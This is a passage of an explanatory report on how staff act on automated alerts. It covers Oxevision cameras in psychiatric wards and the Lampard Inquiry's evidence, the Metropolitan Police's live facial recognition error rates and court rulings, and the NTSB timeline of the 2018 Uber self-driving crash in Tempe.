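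Staff were also short of time. Brian O'Donnell told the inquiry that it was sometimes practically impossible to check every patient as often as the rules required. On a hypothetical ward with 16 patients who each need a check every 15 minutes, one member of staff would have to complete 64 checks an hour, or more than one a minute, including the walk between rooms. Under such conditions, staff could use a camera to finish the round even if the policy forbids replacing visits with camera checks.

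Jill Archibald, a consultant nurse who gave expert evidence, has used Oxevision and said that it had not saved time. The ward had to assign somebody to carry the portable device and respond to its alerts, which added "an extra layer of work", but staff could learn what was happening in bedrooms when they were elsewhere. She welcomed technology that assists staff, but saw no direct link between Oxevision and better care in the cases she had reviewed for the inquiry.

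Other witnesses were more positive. Chloe Cawston said the system was good for monitoring physical health and sleep, though some staff had misused it. She agreed that it should not replace in-person checks. Bunting thought it was intrusive but saw one clear benefit, that it gave staff less opportunity to write up observations after the event.

That could improve accountability. Louise Borton, another Essex witness, knew of concerns that staff were recording observations later than the time they entered. An automatic record of when someone looked would be harder to backdate. But the CNTW leaflet says the system deletes clear recordings after 24 hours, and Oxehealth's *Oxevision is a tool that helps staff care for patients more safely* says each provider chooses whether to keep them even that long. If doubts about a check arise two days later and nobody has saved a clip, investigators will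 have no footage to compare with the written record.

### What the effectiveness studies can show

Oxehealth told the inquiry that its system plays a critical role in preventing harm. Some trusts have also reported good results. CNWL, a London trust, introduced Oxevision on ten wards between November 2020 and March 2021 and concluded that it could improve safety and the quality of care (CNWL, 2023). The trust added that several other projects it had been running to reduce assaults and falls could have contributed to the improvement.

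This is confounding, where two things change together and nobody can tell which one had the effect. A randomised trial guards against it by choosing at random which patients, rooms or wards get the system. Donnelly and Christodoulou examined 45 papers and found no randomised trial of Oxevision in psychiatric wards. The studies they discussed at the hearing mostly compared incidents before and after a hospital installed Oxevision.

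Three of those studies came from one trust, Coventry and Warwickshire. In 2022, Ndebele and colleagues reported on a men's psychiatric intensive care ward with cameras in 12 bedrooms. The study covered 31 patients and compared the year before installation with the year after. Assaults fell, and so did the use of fast-acting sedatives after assaults. But the fall in assaults in bedrooms, where the cameras were, was not statistically significant, so it could easily have arisen by chance. Two of the authors worked for Oxehealth.

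Wright and Singh studied two dementia wards, where patients had fewer falls at night after the cameras were installed. Staff also spent 71% fewer hours on enhanced observation, but the trust changed its policy during the study, so the researchers did not analyse that figure further.

In 2024, Ndebele and colleagues used a stronger design, comparing one men's and one women's ward that had the cameras with similar wards that did not. They reported a 44% relative reduction in self-harm in bedrooms. Self-harm fell by only 22% on the wards with cameras, which was not statistically significant. The relative reduction was larger because self-harm rose on the comparison wards. The table shows the calculation, with every ward starting at 100. The rise of 39 is inferred from the two published percentages.

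| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards with cameras | 100 | 78 | −22% |
| Comparison wards | 100 | 139 | +39% |

Relative reduction = 1 − (78 ÷ 139) = 44%

A paper by Chua and colleagues argued that setting a fall on one ward against a rise on another "exaggerates the apparent effect". Donnelly and Christodoulou thought the criticism was fair, but comparing wards in this way is not wrong in itself. If self-harm had risen on many similar wards without cameras, a 22% fall where there were cameras would be impressive. With so few wards, a handful of patients or a staffing problem could explain the rise, and nobody has established the cause.

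Most of the evidence has a narrow base. Health Technology Wales searched for research on room-based monitoring in psychiatric wards and found three sources, all produced by the same research team in the same trust.

Researchers can try to overcome small numbers with a meta-analysis, which combines several studies into one estimate. Kekic and colleagues did this with data from several trusts, and Oxehealth's *Vision-based patient monitoring and management in mental health settings* gives their result as a 39% fall in self-harm relative to wards without the system. Their method gives more weight to the more precise studies:

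Combined effect = sum of (each effect ÷ its variance) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ each variance)

This reduces random error if every study measures the same underlying effect, but it cannot correct a bias that the studies share. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, criticised the paper for combining dissimilar data from different wards and trusts. The paper did not report how severe the self-harm was or how often it happened, so readers could not tell how many serious injuries a 39% fall might represent.

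The journal later retracted the paper for a different reason. Some of its authors worked for Oxehealth and had listed the company as their employer, but did not repeat this in the conflicts of interest section. The journal's reviewers saw papers without the authors' names and employers, so they could not have known. Kekic disagreed with the retraction on behalf of all the authors. The omission deprived the reviewers of a reason to examine the numbers more closely, though it does not make the numbers wrong.

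Kekic and colleagues published an extended version in 2026, with data from six trusts on self-harm, falls, assaults, physical restraint and rapid sedation. They described "a promising association" and called for better-controlled studies. Donnelly and Christodoulou also gave this version little weight, because it used the same kind of small before-and-after comparison and did not formally test whether the results were similar enough to combine.

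Griffiths and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of cameras and other surveillance in psychiatric care in *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives* (2024). They did not attempt a meta-analysis because the results were too different to combine, and they found too little evidence to conclude that such technology improves safety or cuts costs. Nine of the studies were about camera systems like Oxevision. Eight of these declared a conflict of interest and were rated low for quality. The ninth, Dewa and colleagues' study at Broadmoor, declared no conflict and was not rated low.

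That study consists of interviews with staff and patients, so it cannot show whether the system prevents harm. Most interviewees found the technology acceptable. Some patients described paranoia, anxiety and embarrassment at being watched, whether by the camera or by staff at the door.

In a published critique, Porter and Edwards objected to how the Broadmoor study handled the system's functions, its legal basis and research ethics. Dewa and colleagues replied that they had reported what people told them and had not set out to study the legal issues. They had used the Health Research Authority's decision tool, which classed the work as a service evaluation rather than research because the hospital was already using the cameras. They also denied recommending a trial in which Oxevision would replace visits, and said they had suggested a pilot study of the system "with and without physical checks".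 But in any group without physical checks, the camera would replace them. Such a pilot could be worth running with strong safeguards, because it would test a substitution that some wards have already made without any study.

The statisticians Donnelly and Christodoulou concluded that the research gives "only limited and cautious support" for Oxevision in psychiatric wards. They found low to moderate support that it may improve some safety outcomes. About a third of the papers they reviewed had a conflict of interest at the time of the work, though they did not notice a systematic bias in the results.

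Fiona Scolding, the barrister for Oxehealth, said that doctors often rely on observational studies, that companies often pay for research on their own products, and that psychiatric wards have too few beds for very large trials. She also suggested that it would be unethical to withhold a treatment that researchers already know to be useful. Donnelly agreed that this would be a problem if there were compelling evidence of a benefit, but said that the case is different when nobody is yet certain what the benefit is. A trial would be possible but difficult, partly because some patients could not consent.

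A good trial would also need to record how often staff went to the room and how long they took to answer an alert. If self-harm and visits both fell, patients might be safer from self-harm but more neglected. The statisticians' report said a high-quality evaluation would look at such side effects, including staff workload and relationships with patients. Existing studies have done this unevenly.

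### A saving that depends on fewer observations

*Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units*, published by England's care regulator, the CQC, lists lower costs among the purposes of these systems. Four papers estimated the savings, and all four had declared conflicts of interest. Malcolm and colleagues wrote two of them, and their institute received funding from Oxehealth for the work.

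In the first, the saving on acute adult wards depended on a 20% reduction in hours of one-to-one observation. The confidence interval ran from a 36% reduction to a 13% increase, so the data did not show that the hours had fallen. When the researchers left out this reduction, the saving on those wards disappeared.

The second paper estimated that an average-sized psychiatric intensive care ward would save about £72,000 a year. The estimate assumed 7% fewer hours of one-to-one observation, although the data were also compatible with a 41% increase. Without that assumption, the estimated saving was £1,140.

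A trust that expects to save £72,000 therefore needs its staff to spend fewer hours on the observation that Oxevision is not supposed to replace. Those hours could fall without Oxevision replacing observation if patients who sleep better recover faster and doctors then decide that fewer of them need someone at their side. But the studies do not establish that this happens. If it doesn't, managers who have budgeted for the saving may cut the hours anyway, leaving fewer people on the ward to answer the alerts.

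An estimate by Buckley and colleagues drew on clinical results from five trusts. Oxehealth shared in the decision to publish the paper and reviewed the final manuscript, although none of the authors worked there. Christodoulou said this was not usual practice, because it could allow an outside party to block results it disliked. The journal retracted the paper on 15 July 2026, eight days before she gave evidence. Its reasons included inconsistent data sources, the authors' lack of access to all the clinical data, and a risk of bias they had not adequately addressed. All the authors agreed to the retraction.

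Donnelly expected most NHS managers to have little training in statistics and to usually rely on summaries. A manager who read only the summary of Malcolm and colleagues' first paper would have learned that the system was "likely to be cost saving" but missed the wide range of uncertainty, which was in a table later in the paper.

### Consent on a locked ward

Many trusts that use Oxevision have had to decide whether the camera is on if a patient says nothing. Under an opt-out policy, it is on unless the patient objects. CNTW's leaflet describes such a policy, and Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys has one too. Under an opt-in policy, the camera stays off until the patient agrees.

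The choice between opt-in and opt-out matters a great deal on a psychiatric ward, because people often arrive in crisis. Someone who is frightened, sedated or hearing voices may not read a leaflet or know there is anything to object to. Under an opt-out policy, the camera stays on if they say nothing. It is difficult to call this consent, since the trust has no evidence that the patient understood or agreed.

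The law in England presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and detention under the Mental Health Act 1983 does not by itself show otherwise. A detained patient may understand what the camera does and refuse it. If a patient is unable to understand or weigh the information, even temporarily, staff have to decide in that patient's best interests and consider whether something less restrictive would serve the same purpose. They should also ask the patient again when their condition improves. An opt-in policy makes it more likely that someone will make and record such a decision, because the camera stays off without one.

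At the Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys trust, the clinical team can override a patient's decision to opt out. This may be justified, for example if the patient's life is at risk and the team can explain how the camera would help. But if staff can overrule a refusal, the patient is only stating a preference, and the trust should not describe the camera as something patients can decline.

Patients may not be entirely free to refuse the camera, even when staff respect a refusal. They depend on the same staff for permission to go out and for their eventual discharge, so they may worry about appearing uncooperative. Refusing may also mean more checks at the door through the night, which some people find worse than the camera.

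Patients also need accurate information, and campaigners say they have not always had it. Hat Porter, a researcher who represents the campaign group Stop Oxevision, told the inquiry about vague terms such as "optical sensor", trusts that relied on posters to explain the system, and uncertainty about what it records. Donnelly said that people with incomplete information might decide differently if they had all of it.

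The Broadmoor interviews support the campaigners on recording. Staff there tried to reassure patients that the camera was not recording them all the time. CNTW tells its patients that the system records clear video and deletes it a day later. NSUN, a network run by people with experience of mental distress, reports that Oxehealth conceded at the inquiry's October 2025 hearings that the system records. Practice may differ between hospitals because Oxehealth lets providers choose whether to keep video. But patients can't agree to being filmed unless staff know whether filming takes place.

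A bedroom camera may record people undressing, having sex, crying or hurting themselves. Blurring gives some protection when an alert comes, but staff who check a pulse with the camera see a clear image and cannot know beforehand whether the patient is dressed. A nurse who looks through the door may also see someone naked, but the patient has some chance of noticing the nurse. They may never know that someone looked through the camera, or who it was.

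According to Patient Safety Learning, campaigners told the inquiry that many patients had found the technology "intrusive, undignified, dehumanising and traumatising". This evidence does not show how common such experiences are, because people who had a bad experience are more likely to contact a campaign. The interviews at Broadmoor were mostly favourable, but they do not show this either, because they come from a single hospital where every patient is detained. NSUN cites a 2023 report in which the Chief Inspector of Prisons considered the system "intrusive and unnecessary" as a routine practice.

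Trusts have a financial reason to prefer opt-out. Christodoulou agreed that any saving would shrink if patients declined to use the system. Donnelly added that the cost might not fall as well, depending on whether a trust pays per patient or per room with a camera. This is a good reason for someone other than the buyer to check how a trust obtains consent, although it doesn't prove that money determined any trust's policy.

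### Miss B and the change of policy in Essex

In March 2026, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates complaints against the NHS, ruled on a complaint from a patient known as Miss B. Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026) says that the ombudsman ordered Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust to compensate her for failings in how it had used Oxevision in her treatment, and to change its latest Oxevision policy. The ruling carries more weight than an allegation because it came from an official body, but it concerned one patient's treatment and did not decide whether other trusts may use the system.

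The trust then carried out what it called a rapid review, which considered whether to pause the system or continue "with immediate controls in place". The trust kept using the system but changed to an opt-in policy. Staff now leave the camera off unless the patient gives informed consent. The trust also commissioned a wider review of the technology.

The trust had already been warned about how it obtained consent for Oxevision. According to Stop Oxevision, a 2025 review of the consent process offered only "limited assurance", a phrase auditors use when they find significant weaknesses.

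The new policy deals with patients' silence, but it cannot ensure that people on a ward choose freely. Its value will depend on who asks for consent, how they explain the recording, and whether patients can easily change their minds. It also creates a practical risk, because only some rooms on a ward will now have a working camera, and staff who have come to depend on alerts could forget which patients have no working camera. To be safe, staff would need to make the same checks in every room.

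### National guidance and the call for a halt

NHS England, which oversees the health service, has acted mainly by writing to trusts and following up. Stop Oxevision's *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026) says NHS England first wrote to trusts about the technology in 2023, more than two years after people raised concerns with it. NHS England later referred ten trusts to the Care Quality Commission, the regulator behind the evidence review, after Stop Oxevision had itself examined trusts' practice. Stop Oxevision accuses the national bodies of passing responsibility to one another.

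Oxehealth says it recommends that providers follow the national guidance on consent, but practice varies widely. Leicestershire Partnership Trust tried Oxevision and decided against it because it found the evidence insufficient and already had other technology for some of the same purposes. Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys kept the system but is reviewing it and may stop using it. The inquiry's lawyer said in July that there was "no settled national consensus".

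Archibald proposed rules that would allow its use to continue. Staff should have a clinical reason for using the camera and the patient's consent. The system should log each person who looks, so that others can check. National standards should set the minimum staff response to an alert. Audits should ask patients and families about their experience, and training should be face to face and test staff competence. A log and a minimum response would have helped in the situation Low described, where an alert sounded and it was unclear who had to act.

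In December 2025, the barrister for the campaign group Stop Oxevision asked Baroness Lampard to recommend that the Essex trust stop using the cameras in bedrooms within three months. Lawyers for bereaved families and for INQUEST, a charity concerned with deaths in state care, have supported this request. NSUN's *the Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech* calls for an immediate end to their use throughout the NHS.

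The Lampard Inquiry's *October 2026 Hearing* (2026) announced further hearings from 5 October to consider interim recommendations, which the chair can make before the inquiry ends. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026), she said she would make them if she identified issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety". On 21 October, after those hearings, Stop Oxevision was still calling for interim recommendations to remove the system in Essex and nationally. The chair does not appear to have issued any by early December 2026.

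A halt would end the filming and stop staff from using the camera in place of a visit. It would also leave patients wholly dependent on the rounds that O'Donnell said staff could not always complete, so a trust that switched the cameras off would need enough staff to check on patients in person.

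## Police officers and live facial recognition alerts

Live facial recognition monitors passers-by in the street, and the police are looking for almost none of them. Software compares each face with photographs of people the police want to find. When it finds a close match, it alerts officers, who must quickly decide whether to stop someone who may already be walking away.

London's Metropolitan Police Service (the Met) first used live facial recognition in 2016 and made it routine in January 2020. Researchers watched its officers during the trials, and the force now publishes figures for each deployment. There is therefore better evidence of what people do with an alert here than in schools.

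### From watchlist to stop

The Met's current policy on live facial recognition dates from September 2024. Two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), described how it works in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, their ruling on whether it was lawful.

Before a deployment, the police compile a watchlist of photographs, and the software turns each one into numbers that describe the face. Cameras, usually on a van, film a stretch of pavement, and the software does the same for every face that passes. It then compares each passing face with those on the list and gives each pair a similarity score. The score measures how alike the two faces are, not the probability that they belong to the same person.

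If the score exceeds a threshold, nearby officers receive an alert showing both images on a device. The Met used a threshold of 0.6 until June 2024 and has used a stricter 0.64 since late July of that year. Specially trained "engagement officers" compare the two faces by eye and decide whether the match is plausible and whether to approach the person.

Under the policy, officers must not stop someone automatically because of an alert. But once they have assessed the match, "the general expectation" is that they will engage with the person, which may mean only asking a few questions. An alert alone is not enough reason to arrest, search or detain anyone, so officers should normally make further enquiries first. They have much more information than the police who drove to Kenwood High School had, because they can see both images, look at the person and ask who they are.

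### What researchers saw in the London trials

The Met ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed the last six and published their results in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019). The software raised 42 alerts that the researchers could analyse. Officers dismissed 16 as not credible and judged the other 26 credible enough to act on. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22, and identity checks showed that the software had misidentified 14 of them and correctly identified eight.

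Police checked the identity of 22 of the 42 people the system matched. Eight of those matches were correct and 64% were wrong. Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whom officers dismissed or the four they lost. Some news reports concluded that the system was wrong four times out of five, but the evidence doesn't support this, because that figure counts the 20 unchecked matches as errors.

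If the officers were right about all 16 alerts they dismissed, they received at least 30 false alerts and acted on 14 of them, or almost half. The hypothetical reviewer of gun alerts in the first section let through only 1%.

Fussey and Murray found that officers tended to presume they should intervene. An officer who presumes this looks for a reason not to stop someone, and seldom finds one when the two faces are similar. Automation bias may have contributed, but the study had no group of officers comparing the same pairs of faces without an alert, so it cannot show how many of the 14 mistakes the software caused. Some pairs might have misled anyone. Officers may also have doubted a match but stopped the person anyway, because a needless conversation seemed a smaller mistake than letting a wanted person go.

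Fussey returned to the subject with Bethan Davies and Martin Innes in a 2021 article, *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion in Digital Policing*, which also drew on a trial in South Wales. They argue that police discretion affects what the software can achieve, and that the software and the setting in turn affect how officers use their discretion.

The officer's check of an alert is less independent than it sounds. The police choose the photographs, the place and the match threshold, so an alert already depends on several police decisions. The engagement officer then sees the passer-by for the first time as a possible match for a wanted person. On an ordinary patrol, an officer might notice odd behaviour and wonder who someone was, but after an alert the officer is already suspicious, and ordinary behaviour such as hurrying or looking away may seem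 to confirm the suspicion.

### Stopped in place of his brother

Shaun Thompson's experience shows that an alert can lead to a stop even when officers doubt it. Thompson, a Black Londoner, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols areas affected by youth violence. On 23 February 2024, he walked past the Met's cameras near London Bridge, and the software matched him with his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breaching bail, after he was accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

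According to Holgate and Farbey, officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but they still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. He showed them a photograph of his passport on his phone, and they ended the encounter after checking the police's national database for information about his brother.

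Once the alert had come, Thompson had to show that he was somebody else. The officers did not simply accept the match, however, so this is not a clear case of automation bias. Comparing the two faces again would have helped little because the brothers look alike. The passport and the police record helped because they were separate evidence.

Police stopped Thompson under an earlier policy. The current policy forbids automatic stops, but its "general expectation" is a milder, written form of the presumption that Fussey and Murray observed. Officers who decide not to approach someone are departing from what the force normally expects, and they may feel they need to justify that decision.

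The Met agreed to pay Thompson a settlement in December 2024, and he withdrew the part of his legal claim about the stop. As a result, no court decided whether the Met had breached his rights that day.

### One system, two error rates

The Metropolitan Police's annual report of October 2025 covers the year to September 2025. Live facial recognition deployments led to 962 arrests in that year, and more than a quarter of those arrested were involved in violence against women and girls, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced ten false alerts, a rate that the force gives as 0.0003% (BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*). Officers arrested none of the ten people wrongly flagged, and did not stop four of them.

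That rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of faces scanned, which is the chance that a passer-by is wrongly flagged. An officer who receives an alert needs to know what share of alerts are false. When the 2019 study appeared, the Met objected to its error rate and preferred to divide the mistakes by all the faces scanned, which gave about 0.1%, though both calculations were correct.

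| Period | False alerts per face scanned | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Six observed trials, published 2019 | About 1 in 1,000 (the Met's figure) | 14 of the 22 that police checked |
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 1 in 33,435 | 2.1% |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | Fewer than 1 in 300,000 | About 1% at most |

The two rates in the middle row differ by a factor of about 700 because the software raised about one alert for every 700 faces. A per-face rate will look tiny wherever few people trigger an alert.

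The 1% in the last row is an upper limit. If each of the 962 arrests began with a correct alert, there were at least 972 alerts, of which ten were false. The real share of false alerts was probably lower. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group that opposes the technology, objects that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest, which suggests that there were about 2,000 alerts or more and that about 0.5% of them were false.

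By either measure, the system has improved greatly since the trials. It also does far better than the gun detectors in schools, partly because people on a watchlist are much more common than guns. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists four deployments in early January, in Ilford, Harrow, Harlesden and Hammersmith, that scanned about 61,000 faces. They produced 33 alerts, all of which the force recorded as true. That is about one person on the watchlist for every 1,850 faces, compared with one gun in 100 million scenes at the hypothetical school.

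Officers are right to trust such a system more than a principal should trust a gun alert, but its rare mistakes are hard to catch. The whole force gets about ten false alerts a year, so most engagement officers will seldom see one, and when they do, it will involve two people who look alike. Holgate and Farbey count 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025, four of which led to no contact with the person. So comparing faces by eye prevented at most a third of the possible mistaken stops, and perhaps fewer if some of those four people had walked away. Twelve cases are too few for a firm estimate, but they do not suggest that officers catch most of the software's mistakes.

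Nobody knows how many wanted people walk past the cameras without triggering an alert. The Met's log records true alerts, false alerts and arrests, but not misses. Tests with known faces can estimate the miss rate, but on the street the system deletes the data of everyone it does not match, which protects privacy but prevents anyone from checking for misses afterward.

A deployment can also have a low rate of false alerts and still not be useful. British Transport Police, which covers the railways, spent £320,000 on a trial in London that scanned more than 500,000 faces. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the trial produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. The trial made fewer errors per face scanned than the Met did.

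### The ethnicity of the people wrongly flagged

Eight of the ten people the Met's system wrongly flagged were from Black ethnic backgrounds. The force replied that the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant", according to the BBC.

Ten cases are too few to give a precise error rate for each group, but they can still show a pattern that would be unlikely by chance. If half the people scanned had been Black and the mistakes had fallen at random, the chance that eight or more of the ten would be Black would have been about 5%. If 30% had been Black, the chance would have been about 1 in 600. Only about one Londoner in seven is Black, so the Met's reply depends heavily on what share of the people scanned were Black.

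Where the Met sends its vans affects how many Black people are wrongly flagged. The London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026) presents the findings of Garbett, a Green Party politician, who reported that more than half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average Black populations. The watchlist matters too. If a high proportion of the people on it are Black, a Black passer-by is more likely to resemble one of them, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

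The software may not be the cause. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's system at a threshold of 0.6 and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender. Nobody disputed this result in Thompson's case. But people's risk on the street could still differ, because it also depends on the locations, the watchlist and the officers. To settle the matter, the Met would have to estimate the ethnic mix of the people it scans and publish that estimate with the false alerts.

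### The police case

The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition watchlist held about 16,800 faces in January 2026, more than any officer could memorise. By April 2026, the force had used the software to make more than 2,100 arrests. Those arrested included people wanted for rape, domestic abuse and child sexual offences, according to the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. Police had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,400 people arrested by the previous autumn.

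The technology may also be fairer than some alternatives. A stop that begins with an alert has a photograph, a reason for including that person on the list and a record of the time, while a stop based on an officer's hunch may have none of these, and a hunch can be biased too. People stopped by mistake can usually prove it within minutes, although Thompson's anger and distress show that even a short stop can do harm.

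The Metropolitan Police tried fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests and a 10.5% fall in crime compared with the same period a year earlier. Offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The evidence that they reduce crime is weaker because, as in the early Oxevision studies, other changes may have contributed to the fall.

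### Scanned without being asked

The police cannot ask for consent before a scan, because the software has to examine a face to find out whether it is on the watchlist. The Met relies instead on public notice, rapid deletion and limits on who can go on the watchlist.

The police force should announce deployments in advance on its website and other channels such as social media, except in urgent cases or where a warning would reveal intelligence. On the day, it uses marked vehicles, officers who can answer questions, and signs outside the area where the cameras can capture a usable image of a face. Someone who notices a sign in time can take another route. This gives them more choice than a pupil or a detained patient has, but it helps little if their workplace or bus stop is on the other side of the cameras.

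If there is no alert, the system immediately deletes the numbers that describe the person's face, and officers watching the live footage see that face blurred. The force generally deletes the footage within 31 days and the watchlist within 24 hours.

The watchlist for a crime hotspot can include people who are suspected of certain types of offence, wanted by the courts or under certain court orders. Police can also add missing people, vulnerable people and victims of serious crime if they have specific intelligence about the location. A correct match therefore does not always indicate wrongdoing. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their restrictions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The software may have identified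 all 86 correctly, but the other 79 stops did not lead to an arrest for a breach.

A longer watchlist also leads to more false alerts for people who are not on it, because each added photograph is another one a passer-by might resemble. In the National Physical Laboratory's tests, the software wrongly flagged about one face in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000 people and one in 6,000 with a watchlist of 10,000. The watchlists for the four January deployments ranged only from 16,834 to 16,846 names, although the locations were in different parts of London. This suggests that most people on the lists were wanted across the city and had little to do with the street where the cameras stood.

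### Bridges and the limits on police discretion

Ed Bridges brought the first major legal challenge. He believed that South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping and again at a peaceful protest against the arms trade (Fussey and Murray, 2023). He relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A public body may interfere with this right only "in accordance with the law" and when necessary for a purpose such as preventing crime.

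The High Court accepted in 2019 that a scan interferes with private life even if the police keep the data only for a moment, because the software extracts information that identifies a person. But it ruled that the existing law was sufficient. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2020. It found that the rules left individual officers too much discretion because they did not make clear whom the police could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. One watchlist category was "other persons where intelligence is required", and the policies set no criteria for choosing a location.

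Bridges lost on proportionality, which asks whether the benefit of an interference justifies its effect on people's rights. The Court of Appeal considered the effect on him negligible, since the system would have deleted his data almost at once. It added that a negligible effect on one person does not become weightier because many others are affected in the same way. That is reasonable if the harm is only the sum of many tiny intrusions, but less convincing if the concern is how a city changes when the police can check every face in a crowd, because that harm depends on scale. Under the Met's own policy, a deployment becomes harder to justify as the number of people affected rises.

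The Court of Appeal also found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force said that officers checked every match. The judges considered this an important safeguard but not a substitute for investigating the software, and noted that people also misidentify faces. European Union law puts more weight on human checking and requires two people to verify some such matches.

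### Thompson's challenge fails

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's 2024 policy on similar grounds. They argued that it still let officers use the cameras at almost any busy place in London. The court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026.

The judges found that the policy resolved the questions raised in *Bridges*. The Met may use the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, or where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present. A crime hotspot is an area about 300 to 500 metres across whose crime rate, or rise in crime, is in the top quarter for its part of London. To find hotspots, the force divides the city into fixed hexagons and scores each by the number, seriousness and frequency of its crimes. The policy also allows the force to use "operational experience",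 which Thompson and Carlo considered too vague. The judges took this to mean the force's collective knowledge, not one officer's instinct (High Court's *Press Summary* (2026)).

Thompson and Carlo wanted to use a mathematician's analysis of how much of London the policy covered, but the court refused it as irrelevant to the legal question. Under this test, a very broad power can still be lawful if clear rules prevent officers from using it arbitrarily. Whether the police scan too many people is a question of proportionality, which the claimants had not raised. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

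The ruling therefore doesn't settle whether scanning millions of people is justified. Thompson and Carlo also didn't bring a claim under the equality duty, on which Bridges had won. The judges declined to consider what effects permanent cameras like those in Croydon might have, because they thought that would be speculation. By October 2026, the Met was planning to install permanent cameras that December on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street (Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026)).

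### A law still to come

As of early December 2026, Britain has no statute specifically about police use of facial recognition. The police rely on their general common-law duty to prevent and detect crime, within limits set by data protection, equality and human rights law and by their own policies. The Home Office calls the existing rules a "vast patchwork".

After a public consultation, the government announced on 4 November 2026 that it would legislate. It plans a legally binding code of practice for police, independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and an independent watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. The proposals would form part of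 a Police Reform Bill for England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who currently oversees the area, supports the plan but wants Parliament to define the safeguards.

The law would also require police use to be proportionate and "intelligence led", so that officers use the technology only when they believe wanted people *could* be present. The claimant in Bridges had asked for a stricter rule, requiring reasonable suspicion or a real probability that someone the police sought might be there, but the courts did not consider it necessary. With more than 16,000 people on a watchlist, wanted people could be present on almost any busy London street, and the software found at least two of them in each of the four January deployments. If Parliament wants this requirement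 to limit where the cameras go, it will have to define how likely a match must be or how serious the offence must be.

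## The 2018 Tempe crash and the blaming of the last person in the chain

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a main road. Uber was developing self-driving software, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to take over if it failed. The software alerted her a fifth of a second before the collision, whereas police officers who receive a facial recognition alert can compare two photographs before they act. Vasquez later pleaded guilty to a crime, and prosecutors never charged Uber.

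### From first detection to impact

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The table follows the timeline in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
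|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Moving along the next lane and standing still, alternately |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
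| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds and software plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | – | Vasquez takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away, but the software could not correctly predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

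Uber's engineers added the one-second delay deliberately because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When a situation called for very hard braking, the software waited a second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software braked if it could still avoid a collision within its braking limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because the designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

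The alert was useless to Vasquez because she had already looked up about a second before impact, and it left her only a fifth of a second, in which the car covered about 12 feet.

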